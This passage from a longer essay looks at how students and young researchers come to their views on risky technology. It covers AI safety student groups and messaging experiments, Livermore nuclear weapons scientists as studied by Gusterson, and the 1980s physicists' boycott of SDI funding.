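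The strongest experiments had proper control groups, though again the participants came from the general public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and might have been due to chance.

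They mainly wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs, as critics of existential risk often complain. They found no consistent sign that it does. People rated the immediate harms as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had read. If students respond similarly, teaching them about one kind of risk needn't distract them from the other.

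Nearer harms may still be the better way to hold people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about unemployment, damaged relationships and mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, so they have an interest in learning which messages work, but also in finding some that do.

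None of these experiments tested whether people would turn down a project or a grant, and all but Gates's interviews ended within hours. They suggest that arguments can slightly change a newcomer's estimate of the risk, mostly raising it if the newcomer hears only one side. Lasting change probably depends on whether the newcomer then spends time with people who take the argument seriously.

### What student groups do

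Campus AI safety groups are largely an attempt to provide those people. Students usually join through an "introductory fellowship", a reading course in which a handful of them meet weekly for a couple of months to discuss papers with an older student. Groups also run talks, socials and small research projects, and direct their keenest members to outside training programmes. At Harvard, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* has given students access to workshops with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research.

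By July 2026, 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety student group (Chin and Rodskog, 2026, *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*). Outside money has helped these groups grow. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, used to pay student organisers directly, but in 2025 handed that job to Kairos, a smaller organisation that supports the groups. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* offers organisers mentors and funds for their activities, and pays stipends to graduate students.

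Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published unusually detailed figures for its courses in 2025–26:

| Course | Applied | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | about 58 |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | about 22 |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 |

About half of the people in the technical cohorts and 85% of those in the policy cohorts stayed to the end. If those rates held in both terms, roughly 100 of the 169 people accepted completed a course. The group also placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and jobs, including at METR (which evaluates AI models), Anthropic's fellowship, Meta's alignment team and the Georgia House of Representatives.

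We can't tell from these counts what members believed before they joined. But the organisers report that nearly everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in AI safety, had shown an interest in the subject early on. In a separate scheme, about 40 people worked through a demanding technical curriculum with little supervision, and only two were still working with the group afterwards. The Georgia Tech group doesn't seem to be making large numbers of indifferent engineers worried about AI.

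Later-stage fellowships select even more strongly for existing interest in AI safety. ERA's *Our Fellows* includes an undergraduate with an internship at an AI safety laboratory and a master's student who had already done research on safer learning algorithms. If a survey at the end of the summer found ERA's fellows worried about AI, we would learn almost nothing about whether the fellowship had changed their views.

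Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. The survey reached only people who ended up in that work, so it missed students who attended a group's meetings, were not influenced by them, and went into other careers.

But the groups could have a large effect on careers without changing beliefs. A student might arrive at university thinking that AI might well cause a catastrophe, but expecting to go into finance because that is where the jobs are. A group could offer this student friends who share the worry, a mentor, a first project and perhaps a stipend. The student's estimate of the risk may never change, but acting on it becomes much easier. Georgia Tech's organisers describe their work in roughly these terms. They say people need frequent contact before they will consider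 switching careers, and that private conversations do more than blogs or speakers. One student went to a dinner, became an organiser within about a week and is now METR's chief of staff.

That is evidence about entering safety work, which is different from restraint. A member who joins a company's alignment team hasn't refused anything and may be helping the company build its next model.

Something similar happens among researchers who worry about AI for different reasons. *Abstracted Away* (2026) is partly a memoir by researchers who felt alienated from mainstream AI research because their colleagues didn't treat ethical criticism as proper work. They looked elsewhere and found mentors and a reading group at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, where members welcomed criticism of a paper's values and assumptions. They hoped the group would help them become the scholars they wanted to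 be. It gave them confidence and company, but they joined because they already held their critical views.

### Two groups at UCLA

Newcomers may hear different views of AI risk depending on which student group they join. In November 2026, after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic over self-improving AI, a Daily Bruin columnist interviewed the heads of two student groups at the University of California, Los Angeles for *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026). Max Mendoza, an undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy and the president of Bruin AI Safety, said there were no social or economic incentives to build safety into AI models. He said the main bottleneck was changing the incentives of people, companies and countries. William Chang, a doctoral student in applied mathematics who founded the machine learning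 group BruinML, doubted that superintelligence was near, saying that progress isn't linear and that AI still can't show empathy.

Mendoza and Chang differ less than their positions might suggest. Chang also remarked that if OpenAI doesn't develop the next chatbot, "somebody else will", a claim about incentives that Mendoza might endorse. But a first-year student could draw opposite lessons from them, because Mendoza treats the race as a problem to solve, while Chang's remark could equally be taken as a reason not to hold back.

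The views of two students in one opinion column don't show what their groups' members think. We also don't know whether leading a group shaped either man's views, since each presumably founded or joined a group that suited him.

### Recruiting the convinced, or steering the rest?

Critics say that AI safety groups and the wider movement behind them recruit people who already agree, and that they steer the students they recruit. These criticisms are in tension, because a student who already agrees doesn't need steering, but each can be true of different students.

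The groups' own publications lend some support to the first. Chin and Rodskog screen potential founders for "mission alignment". Georgia Tech's organisers advise others to spend their time on a few exceptional members rather than many uninterested ones. This is sensible advice for a small group that wants to produce researchers, but it also means newcomers see the most committed members most often and might mistake their views for the normal range of opinion.

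The second charge is more about the community that students enter. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on reputation and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. According to CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they traced this culture through career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Students meet several of these at once, often before they have published anything. Journalists have been harsher. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Washington Post article on how elite universities became "fixated on the AI apocalypse", in which critics said such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". It calls the article dismissive, with some justification, because a belief can spread through a tight community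 and still be correct.

The more persuasive criticism comes from inside the movement. *Big Picture AI Safety* draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held in 2023 and early 2024, that covered the movement's mistakes. The most common complaints included insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument. All 17 at least somewhat accepted that AI is an existential risk, so they were unlikely to want the movement to fail. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that by building an intellectual world outside academia, safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its problems.

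Organisers reply that they are open about their purpose and welcome disagreement. VAISI, the group at the University of Virginia, states on its home page that advanced AI could bring existential risks, so students can learn its position before they come for the free dinner. The organisers of the 2023 ERA fellowship said they tried to create a culture in which fellows could explore diverse ideas openly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a stricter remedy, in which researchers would have to publish their materials and the results of attempts to find flaws in their work, so that outsiders could check the community's claims.

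The organisers have mixed opinions on openness. At a workshop for leaders of university groups, nine agreed that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk, and almost nobody disagreed. But eight opposed being as truthful as possible in outreach, "including being ~doomy", and only three or four were in favour. That question was badly worded because it combined truthfulness with gloom, and those against may have been objecting only to the gloom.

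High drop-out is probably the best evidence against the charge of steering, since half the students in Georgia Tech's technical course leave it. Better evidence would be how the students' opinions changed, compared with the opinions of those who never got in. In the autumn, the group turned down about 164 applications, and the organisers admit that their selection was noisy and that they lost several good applicants for lack of room. Some of those applicants must have been very like people who got places. A survey of accepted and rejected applicants a year later would be cheap, and it would come closer to showing what the group does than success stories do.

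### Supervisors and the choice of a problem

Supervisors have more power over young researchers than any reading group does. A doctoral student who wants to delay or drop a risky experiment usually has to persuade their supervisor. Even a supervisor with no view about extinction can influence students, because a student whose supervisor has never mentioned the subject may conclude that serious researchers don't discuss it.

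Gates's interviews suggest how this might work. Researchers who wouldn't work on alignment often cited their existing priorities, skills and position, and those who might work on it wanted something that fitted their current research. Nearly two in five interviewees were PhD students, whose research depends heavily on somebody else's grant. At UCLA, computer science laboratories work with companies such as Amazon and Coco Robotics, so a new student there may inherit an industrial partner along with a thesis topic.

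At Georgia Tech, the shortage of supervisors seems to have limited what students interested in AI safety could do. The organisers say that few faculty work in the field, and that members who finish the introductory course have no obvious next step. When the organisers mentored students themselves, they expected only two of six projects to produce anything publishable. Students who want to continue therefore turn to programmes such as SPAR, which offer mentors from outside the university.

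A mentor's influence is hard to measure because students who choose a safety researcher as a mentor will mostly agree with that mentor from the start. *Abstracted Away* describes a similar kind of choice, in which students looked for mentors who had been through similar experiences. A fairer test would use changes of supervisor that the student didn't choose. When a professor leaves for industry, some students move to a colleague with different opinions about risk. If their opinions or choice of projects then shift towards the new supervisor's more than those of students who kept the same supervisor, the students' choice of mentor is a poor explanation for the shift.

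Students can also influence faculty. During 2025–26, the student organisers at Georgia Tech met one-to-one with about eight professors who were new to the group. More than six faculty members have since promised to contribute to an AI safety research centre, and the dean of computing has given permission for it.

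## How did nuclear weapons laboratories form their recruits?

During the Cold War, the American nuclear weapons laboratories controlled much more of a newcomer's surroundings than student groups or supervisors do, including what recruits worked on, whom they could discuss it with and how they earned their colleagues' respect. If employers can shape attitudes to risk, the effect should be visible there. The best evidence comes from the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He found that the people who designed hydrogen bombs slept well and often held liberal opinions.

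The Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bombs had argued openly about how to control them. In November 1945, some of them founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. The group wanted international control of atomic energy, and by 1948 it had nearly 2,500 members, according to its *Our History*. Many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge objected to the first bill on atomic energy, while Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The law that passed in 1946 put the weapons under civilian control, but international control never came.

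Meanwhile, many scientists were leaving Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the bombs. In an interview with Los Alamos Science (1983), the physicist Rosen credited the new director, Norris Bradbury, with helping people decide that staying was in the national interest. Those who stayed were therefore a selected group. Livermore opened in 1952, and most of the people it hired over the following decades had taken no part in the arguments of 1945.

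### Who joined, and why

Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons in San Francisco. In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), a New York Times interview, he recalled debating a Livermore designer, Tom Ramos, at a high school and being shocked that he liked Ramos. In Livermore, Gusterson shared houses with laboratory employees, went to church on Sundays and joined the laboratory's sports leagues. Without a security clearance, he couldn't watch anyone at work, so he relied mainly on interviews. One scientist gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others.

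Gusterson had expected the weapons scientists to be right-wing Republicans. In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a 2016 talk, he said that more of them were liberal than conservative, and that some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. About 70% were active Christians, mostly in mainstream denominations, and he also met Jews, Mormons and a couple of Buddhists. These proportions may not hold for the whole staff, because he met many of the scientists at church, which would inflate the share of churchgoers, and because people tend to recommend colleagues who resemble them. Still, the variety he found is convincing evidence that the laboratory didn't need recruits to share a party or a faith.

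Few weapons scientists told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that they had set out to design nuclear weapons. They talked about teamwork, advanced computers and lasers, and not having to wear a tie. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who criticised the laboratory from within, also cites high pay, job security and generous pensions in *At Peace With The Bomb* (DeWitt, 1989). Many also wanted to avoid the grant applications and competition for tenure at universities and the restrictions of industrial research, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*.

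Individual recruits had quite different reasons:

- One man had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student, then finished his degree when jobs in physics were scarce. He reasoned that conventional weapons actually killed people, while nuclear weapons saved lives by deterring war.
- "Sylvia", a Japanese American designer, had an aunt who suffered radiation sickness after witnessing the bombing of Hiroshima. A summary of Gusterson's work by McMaster University quotes her as saying that she had "a fear of big weapons" and wanted to see for herself what was going on.
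- A man who had escaped from North Korea wanted to help in the struggle against communism.
- Ramos had offers in 1981 from Livermore and from Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. In *Thomas Ramos* (Zierler, 2021), an oral history, he recalls that the weapons work made him hesitate. He chose Livermore because he would do research there, whereas Fermilab wanted him to manage other people's experiments. A day of Chicago weather in January also helped.

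### How a recruit became a weapons scientist

Gusterson argues in *Nuclear Rites* (University of California Press, 1996) that the laboratory changed the people it hired. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, he writes that it "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". The process began with a security clearance. Yee (1998), reviewing the book, notes that Gusterson treats getting one as a rite of passage. The clearance admitted scientists to an exclusive group but also made them watch their own behaviour. For example, they stayed away from peace activists' meetings (*Inside the Bomb Factory*, MIT Technology Review, 1997), which would have been one of the few places to hear the case against their work.

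Scientists also couldn't tell their families what they did. One wife learned about her husband's project only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Secrecy must have made colleagues more important, because nobody else could admire a good design or sympathise over a failed one. It also made leaving harder, because a designer might be unable to show other employers much of his work. Gusterson told MIT News that the scientists had "mortgaged their careers to American national defense".

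Newcomers learned the work as apprentices to experienced designers until they got a nuclear test of their own. In a 2008 interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson explained how this worked:

1. Designers competed to propose new ideas, such as a lighter weapon or one that got a bigger explosion from less plutonium.
2. Review committees chose the few that would go on the test schedule. In the late 1980s, the United States ran about 18 tests a year, at a cost of up to $50 million each.
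3. The chosen designer worked with a large team of chemists, engineers and machinists, often for 70 or 80 hours a week towards the end. Some people slept on cots in their offices.
4. The team lowered the device into a deep hole in the Nevada desert, together with instruments that would measure the explosion in the instant before it destroyed them.
5. The designer then found out whether the device had exploded with the predicted force.

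A successful test raised a designer's standing in the laboratory. Gusterson thinks it also persuaded designers, at an unconscious level, that people control nuclear weapons rather than the reverse. That is hard to check, because interviewees could not confirm an unconscious belief. He also suggests, more simply, that designers loved testing because scientists like doing experiments. A successful test shows that the designer understands the bomb, but it gives no evidence about how a frightened government would use one.

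The laboratory's vocabulary distanced scientists from the victims. They called a bomb a "device" and said its heat "carbonised" people. They also used metaphors of birth, which Gusterson thought might be a form of denial. The scientists replied that people describe any creative work that way.

When Gusterson asked about ethics, each scientist told him that he was lucky to have found someone who thought about the ethics of the work, because the others didn't. He concluded that many of them thought about it privately but that the laboratory gave them no place to discuss it. Like the landlords in the 1972 study, they seem to have misjudged their peers. A recruit who never heard a colleague raise a moral doubt could easily conclude that weapons scientists had none.

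### The scientists' own defence

Paul Brown, a Livermore scientist, answered the laboratory's critics at a conference in January 1989. In *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (Brown, 1989), he said the goal of the research was to avoid war. He argued that the weapons were in use every day because they deterred attack, and that better ones would deter more reliably. He didn't expect technology to solve the underlying conflict, only to "buy time" until politicians could.

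Someone who accepts this would expect a scientist's refusal to do the work to make war slightly more likely. In the formula for restraint, Δ*p*, the amount by which holding back would reduce the chance of disaster, is then negative. A designer could therefore fear nuclear war as much as any protester and conclude that the responsible choice was to keep designing. The same belief also explains why several scientists thought work on napalm, which armies buy in order to use, would be less ethical than work on nuclear weapons.

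Brown also denied that the staff did whatever Washington wanted. While Livermore was developing the warhead for the MX missile, its analysts reported flaws in every plan for basing the missile. The laboratory's experts publicly contradicted the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union was probably breaking a limit on nuclear tests. They also calculated that an early missile defence would need ten times as many rockets if the Soviet Union modernised its forces. Brown described this as professional ethics, and it does show some independence, but a scientist could fully meet this duty to report problems honestly without ever declining to build a weapon.

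Deterrence itself is harder to test. Brown says that each year without a major war adds to the evidence that it works, but the evidence builds slowly. Even with a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, there would have been a 65% chance of getting through the 43 years he mentions without one. The theory is also in tension with the confidence Gusterson found. Scientists told him that "of course" their weapons would never be used, but Brown quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye's argument that weapons with no possibility of use would deter nobody. Someone making the more careful claim that use is possible but very unlikely would need to estimate how unlikely.

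Brown complains, again with Nye's support, that opponents explain away the scientists' motives instead of answering their arguments. This warning fairly applies to ethnography too, because an account of how recruits came to believe in deterrence does not show whether the belief is true. MIT Technology Review criticises Gusterson from the opposite side, for refusing to judge whether the designers were wrong.

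Brown and Gusterson seem to disagree about the facts on one point. Brown writes that he and his colleagues "constantly reason, question, and debate". His main example is a series of private meetings with local Catholics and university staff, which began in the mid-1980s after America's bishops published a letter on nuclear weapons. Almost 100 people attended the seventh meeting. The laboratory had over 8,000 employees, so even if all the attendees worked there, they were little more than 1% of the staff. Brown and Gusterson may still both be right, because scientists could constantly debate treaties and strategy without asking each other whether they should be doing the job.

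Police arrested more than 1,200 people at one demonstration outside the gates in 1982. Brown says the protests made him and his colleagues consider the ethics more thoroughly, which reinforced their existing views.

### What happened to those who came to doubt

The laboratory tolerated some internal critics, though their careers often suffered. DeWitt joined in 1957 and never designed a weapon. In the mid-1970s, he came to believe that the laboratories wanted the arms race to continue indefinitely, and began to say so in public. He kept his job, but his criticism didn't help his career. According to DeWitt, people who didn't share the managers' view of the Soviet Union as a permanent threat didn't rise to high positions.

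Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, disputed the laboratory's claim that it could keep old weapons reliable only by continuing to test. In 1987, six members of Congress asked him for a study, and the director agreed. Brown takes this as proof of the laboratory's openness, although members of Congress had to request the study. Kidder's dissent mattered in 1993, when the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited him and two other physicists to argue against the laboratories' directors over whether to resume testing, and the directors fared badly.

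Roy Woodruff had more to lose, because he ran the weapons design programme. He objected when Edward Teller, one of Livermore's founders, and Lowell Wood gave officials overly optimistic reports about an X-ray laser, which would use a hydrogen bomb to destroy missiles in space. His managers preferred that he not send letters correcting the reports, and he resigned his position. Brown thinks he was right to be concerned. Woodruff still supported research on the laser, so he was arguing for accurate reporting rather than restraint.

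People whose doubts were about the weapons themselves more often left. Donald King, an administrator, quit and joined the antinuclear movement. Theodore Taylor, who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, later worked for their abolition and outlined how his views changed in *Changes of Heart* (Taylor, 1986). Gusterson interviewed three scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. One found the sight spectacular, and another had lasting misgivings. The third was so frightened that he wet himself, and he eventually stopped working on weapons. These few cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that scientists could stay while questioning the laboratory's claims but had little reason to stay if they rejected its purpose.

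### Three generations of designers

Gusterson's later essay and talks describe three ways of learning the trade, which depended on what kind of testing the law allowed:

| Period | How designers learned | What they experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1963 | Tests above ground | Flash, heat and blast |
| 1963 to 1992 | Apprenticeship, then an underground test | Flickering needles, and later a crater |
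| Since 1992 | Computer models, lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion | Three-dimensional images |

He worries that each step made the weapons more abstract and their effects easier to forget. The third witness's reaction makes this plausible, but the other two kept working on weapons, so seeing an explosion didn't reliably turn people against the weapons.

Older designers worried instead about their successors' inexperience. One told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his own judgement. According to an official quoted in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the designers still at work by 2005 who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment could have fitted into one bus. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, describes an engineer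 who feared that younger staff couldn't carry out a test if asked, and who wanted to know how to "save a dying culture".

The generations also disagreed about restraint. During the debate over a test ban in the 1990s, older Livermore scientists still thought they had to explode bombs to be sure they worked, while younger ones believed they could simulate some aspects of a test. This looks like a cohort effect, since each group trusted the method it had trained on. But the younger scientists also had most of their careers ahead of them and more to gain if simulation worked.

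The laboratory as an institution reversed its position even faster. In the late 1980s, it insisted that testing was essential. At O'Leary's meeting in 1993, one of the directors offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before. The programme that followed cost $4.5 billion a year at first. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* (Institute for Advanced Study), Gusterson is struck by how Livermore got its staff to agree on a complete reversal within a decade. The director made his offer before most of the new lasers and computers existed, which suggests that money and the prospect of survival came first, although the equipment did provide evidence that might have changed an honest expert's mind. The government had imposed the moratorium on people who opposed it, and most of them learned to work within it.

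### Changed minds or different people?

Nobody measured the recruits' attitudes before they arrived, so Gusterson's account of how the laboratory reshaped them relies on their memories. His own experience is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. He arrived afraid of the bomb and had nightmares about nuclear war, but over time he came to share the scientists' ease and the nightmares stopped. He had no weapons career to protect, which makes the change stronger evidence of the laboratory's influence. But he described it to Dreifus in 2002, long after the Cold War ended, when many people who had never been near a weapons laboratory had presumably stopped having such nightmares too.

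Selection must explain some of the scientists' ease with the work. Physicists who thought it was wrong rarely applied, and those who were refusing missile defence money on campuses in the mid-1980s were unlikely to have sought jobs at Livermore. Ramos had already served in the army and taught nuclear science at West Point. The Vietnam protester says he had worked out the argument from deterrence, the laboratory's central belief, before he took the job, though he may have learned it there and misremembered when.

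King, the administrator who quit, suggests a third possibility. He thought most employees had joined, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about its morality. If so, the laboratory gave people without firm opinions a way to think about their work after they had accepted the job, rather than converting opponents or attracting believers. Debra Rosenthal's account of Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, is consistent with this, since she reports that ethics was "never a topic of conversation".

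But King could have been making the same mistake as Gusterson's interviewees, each of whom believed that his colleagues didn't think about ethics. He couldn't have told from silence alone whether people were indifferent or privately troubled.

The variety of opinion among Livermore's staff suggests that liberals and Catholics who worked there kept their politics and religion. If the laboratory changed people, it probably changed only their attitudes to weapons work, by making the weapons feel familiar, supplying a justification and leaving little room to discuss doubts. Promotion could also have influenced newcomers. If DeWitt is right that only people with the managers' outlook reached the top, newcomers would have taken their idea of a successful weapons scientist from a group more hawkish than the staff as a whole.

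Researchers could have run a better test by surveying physicists who, like Ramos in 1981, had offers from both a weapons laboratory and a civilian one, then surveying them again five years later. The same design would work today for graduates choosing between a frontier AI company and a university.

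## Why did physicists and their students refuse missile defence money?

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars, funded work on lasers, particle beams, interceptor rockets, sensors and the software to control them.

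Weapons laboratory staff did much of this work, but officials also wanted universities to take part. In the spring of 1985, the programme's Office of Innovative Science and Technology invited academics to propose projects, and it soon received about 3,000 inquiries. The office's director, James Ionson, said that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and make Congress more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected publicly to this use of his university's name. Thousands of physicists and graduate students pledged neither to seek nor to accept SDI money.

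### How the pledge spread

In May 1985, Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student at Cornell, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher there, started a campaign against taking SDI grants. By mid-June they were circulating a petition among the faculty, Physics Today reported. At the University of Illinois, the physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman wrote a petition of their own. Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, reproduces the text that went round the country, which makes its case in four steps:

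1. Nobody can build a defence reliable enough to protect the whole population, and a partial one would speed up the arms race.
2. SDI money is more likely than other funding to bring secrecy onto campus, because successful unclassified projects may become classified.
3. Researchers who take the money lend their institution's name to the programme and help it win support in Congress, even if they oppose it.
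4. The signers will therefore neither solicit nor accept SDI funds, and they encourage others to refuse too.

The signers refused to do even harmless research for SDI because they thought taking part would endorse the programme. By this reasoning, refusing was worthwhile even if somebody else would do the same work, since the replacement's name might lend SDI less credibility. The signers' promise bound only themselves, whereas the AI company staff who petitioned in 2026 asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone.

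The pledge spread among colleagues. At MIT, Vera Kistiakowsky circulated it in the physics department and James Melcher in the engineering departments. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. In October, The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985) reported that 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics at Princeton had signed, along with 25 of 42 mathematicians. At Dartmouth, where one solid-state physicist circulated the text, 65% of physics and chemistry professors signed, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Star Wars Peace Shield or Prelude to a New Arms Race*.

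Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that the organisers had counted about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students as signers by 13 May 1986. *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the antiwar magazine Science for the People, reported that 57% of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments had signed. It gave an American total of just over 7,000 signers, so about nine in ten had joined within the first year.

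Graduate students made up 43% of the signers in May 1986, although the text they signed begins "We, the undersigned science and engineering faculty". One graduate student, at Cornell, had also helped to start the campaign, so newcomers to physics were helping to create the norm of restraint as well as absorbing it from their professors.

### Why it was easy to copy

The pledge fitted on a page, and people could adapt it. Kogut and Weissman left the paragraphs about universities out of the Illinois version. Computer scientists at Berkeley had their own *Statement on Star Wars* (1985). At the University of Washington, 29 faculty, researchers and students in atmospheric sciences signed a similar pledge, which LeBlond (1986) passed on to Canadian scientists in *Letters*.

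Physicists could also sign without agreeing about much except SDI. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against the programme, hired a polling company to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Nearly half (47%) approved of Reagan's general performance, and more approved than disapproved of the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber. But two-thirds thought that SDI was unlikely to protect the whole population, and 83% thought that the Soviet Union could find ways round a system that worked against its current weapons. Their opposition grew as the questions moved from research towards a working system:

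| | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research on SDI | 77% | 21% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Deploying them | 23% | 62% |

Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist, told Physics Today that the idea of a foolproof shield offended his colleagues' scientific judgement more than their morals. This objection helped the pledge spread, but it also limited what signers had committed to, since a physicist who signed only because SDI was hopeless could consistently take money to build a better bomb. Andy Ruina, a professor of mechanics at Cornell, pointed out that plenty of weapons do work, and thought this was an even better reason to refuse to build them.

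The first row of the table is harder to reconcile with the organisers' position, because most physicists wanted somebody to do the basic research that the signers were refusing to do. The two views are compatible if the harm came from endorsing the programme, but not if it came from the research itself.

Bicchieri's account of norms helps explain the speed of the boycott, because a list of colleagues' signatures is good evidence both that they refuse the money and that they think others should. A Princeton student who privately thought SDI absurd could learn that three-quarters of the physics faculty had refused its money. Signatories included the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar and Steven Weinberg, so a newcomer who signed was unlikely to look like a crank. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott as a social movement, adds that the scientists challenged military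 research on campus while presenting themselves in ways that suited existing institutions.

Most people who signed the pledge probably already agreed with it. Most of the Illinois physicists signed within a few months, which left little time for the pledge to change their minds. But Wright recalled that people in Cornell's computer room talked about Star Wars "for weeks and weeks", and he thought the pledge made them consider the programme's politics as well as its physics. No one seems to have surveyed a department before and after the pledge arrived.

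### What did a signature cost?

Roger Newton, a physicist at Indiana University, thought SDI was an enormous waste of money but still disliked the petition. In a letter to Physics Today, he pointed out that many signers worked in fields where they would almost never have done SDI research. He called it hypocritical to pretend to restrain oneself in order to tell others what not to do.

Signing certainly cost some people more than others. Suppose an SDI grant is worth $100,000 a year. An engineer with a one-in-four chance of getting one gives up an average of $25,000 a year by signing, while a cosmologist with a one-in-a-thousand chance gives up $100, though each adds one name to the petition. The director of Cornell's electrical engineering department said that a fifth to a quarter of its faculty had expressed some interest in SDI contracts, so signing could be a real sacrifice for them.

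Scientists in government and industrial laboratories had even more to lose, because they rarely controlled their funding sources. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories said that for them, promising not to work on SDI would amount to resigning. More than 2,100 of them instead signed an appeal asking Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research. They shared many of the academics' objections but chose a form of protest that let them keep their jobs, which suggests that the pledge succeeded on campus partly because academics risked less by signing it.

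The money people stood to lose can't fully explain who signed, though. Princeton's mathematicians presumably had less SDI money to lose than its physicists, but a smaller share of them signed (60% against 75%).

Kogut and Weissman replied to Newton that many signers could easily have applied for SDI money. Kogut was looking for money to build a compact supercomputer, and Weissman had been a consultant on infrared detectors, which missile defences need. They said nobody had claimed that most signers were likely to get SDI money soon. But they said senior signers had risked annoying the agencies that funded their other work, and nearly all the junior ones had "drastically limited their options in the job market".

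Scientists who opposed SDI risked losing other funding. In 1985, the director of an Army construction laboratory at Illinois ordered his staff to end all projects with opponents of SDI, though he withdrew the order after criticism. The following spring, Donald Hicks, the undersecretary of defense in charge of research contracts, said that scientists were free to speak and he was "free not to give the money". The Pentagon said he had been speaking hypothetically. Neither threat shows that a signer lost a grant, but a physicist with an Air Force contract had reason to hesitate before signing.

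The claim about junior signers seems too strong. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a teaching case on research ethics, describes a new graduate student whose supervisor has a grant from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research. The student has no reason to seek funding for several years. Would it be misleading for this student to sign a petition renouncing money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the US missile defence programme?

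The society leaves the question open. The student's promise is truthful and would mislead only readers who took it as a sacrifice. The society also notes that anyone who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently, so the signature is mainly a message to Congress and the public. It is evidence of the student's opinion of SDI, but little evidence of what the student would do if a job depended on it.

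The pledge has no end date, however, so it might limit the student's choice of jobs later. William Sweet, reporting on physics graduates in 1986, found a growing number of complaints about the shortage of jobs outside defence. But the signers had renounced only one military programme, and nobody could make them keep the promise. It is also unclear whether a student whose supervisor later took an SDI grant would have to give up the salary it paid.

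Kistiakowsky saw a different danger for students. She argued in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986) that SDI would distort their choice of thesis by making money available in a few narrow fields, and that after graduating they would have to choose between weapons work and a job that didn't use their training. A student could then end up in missile defence without ever deciding that it was a good idea, much as the Livermore administrator Donald King thought his colleagues had drifted into weapons work.

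### The objection from academic freedom

In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina wrote that he was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues to refuse its money. He argued that academics are right to judge one another's work on its merits, but that this habit becomes harmful when they start to judge which causes are just. He thought even informal pressure could damage the intellectual climate.

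In the pledge, the organisers had already called SDI itself a threat to academic freedom because of the secrecy it might bring. The boycott also left each researcher free to decide. Some opponents of SDI at Cornell had at first wanted to ban the research from campus, but they dropped the idea. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do the work. In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, the biologist Philip Siekevitz replied to Jack Ruina that research money is itself the result of politics, so scientists who resist it should be free to tell their colleagues.

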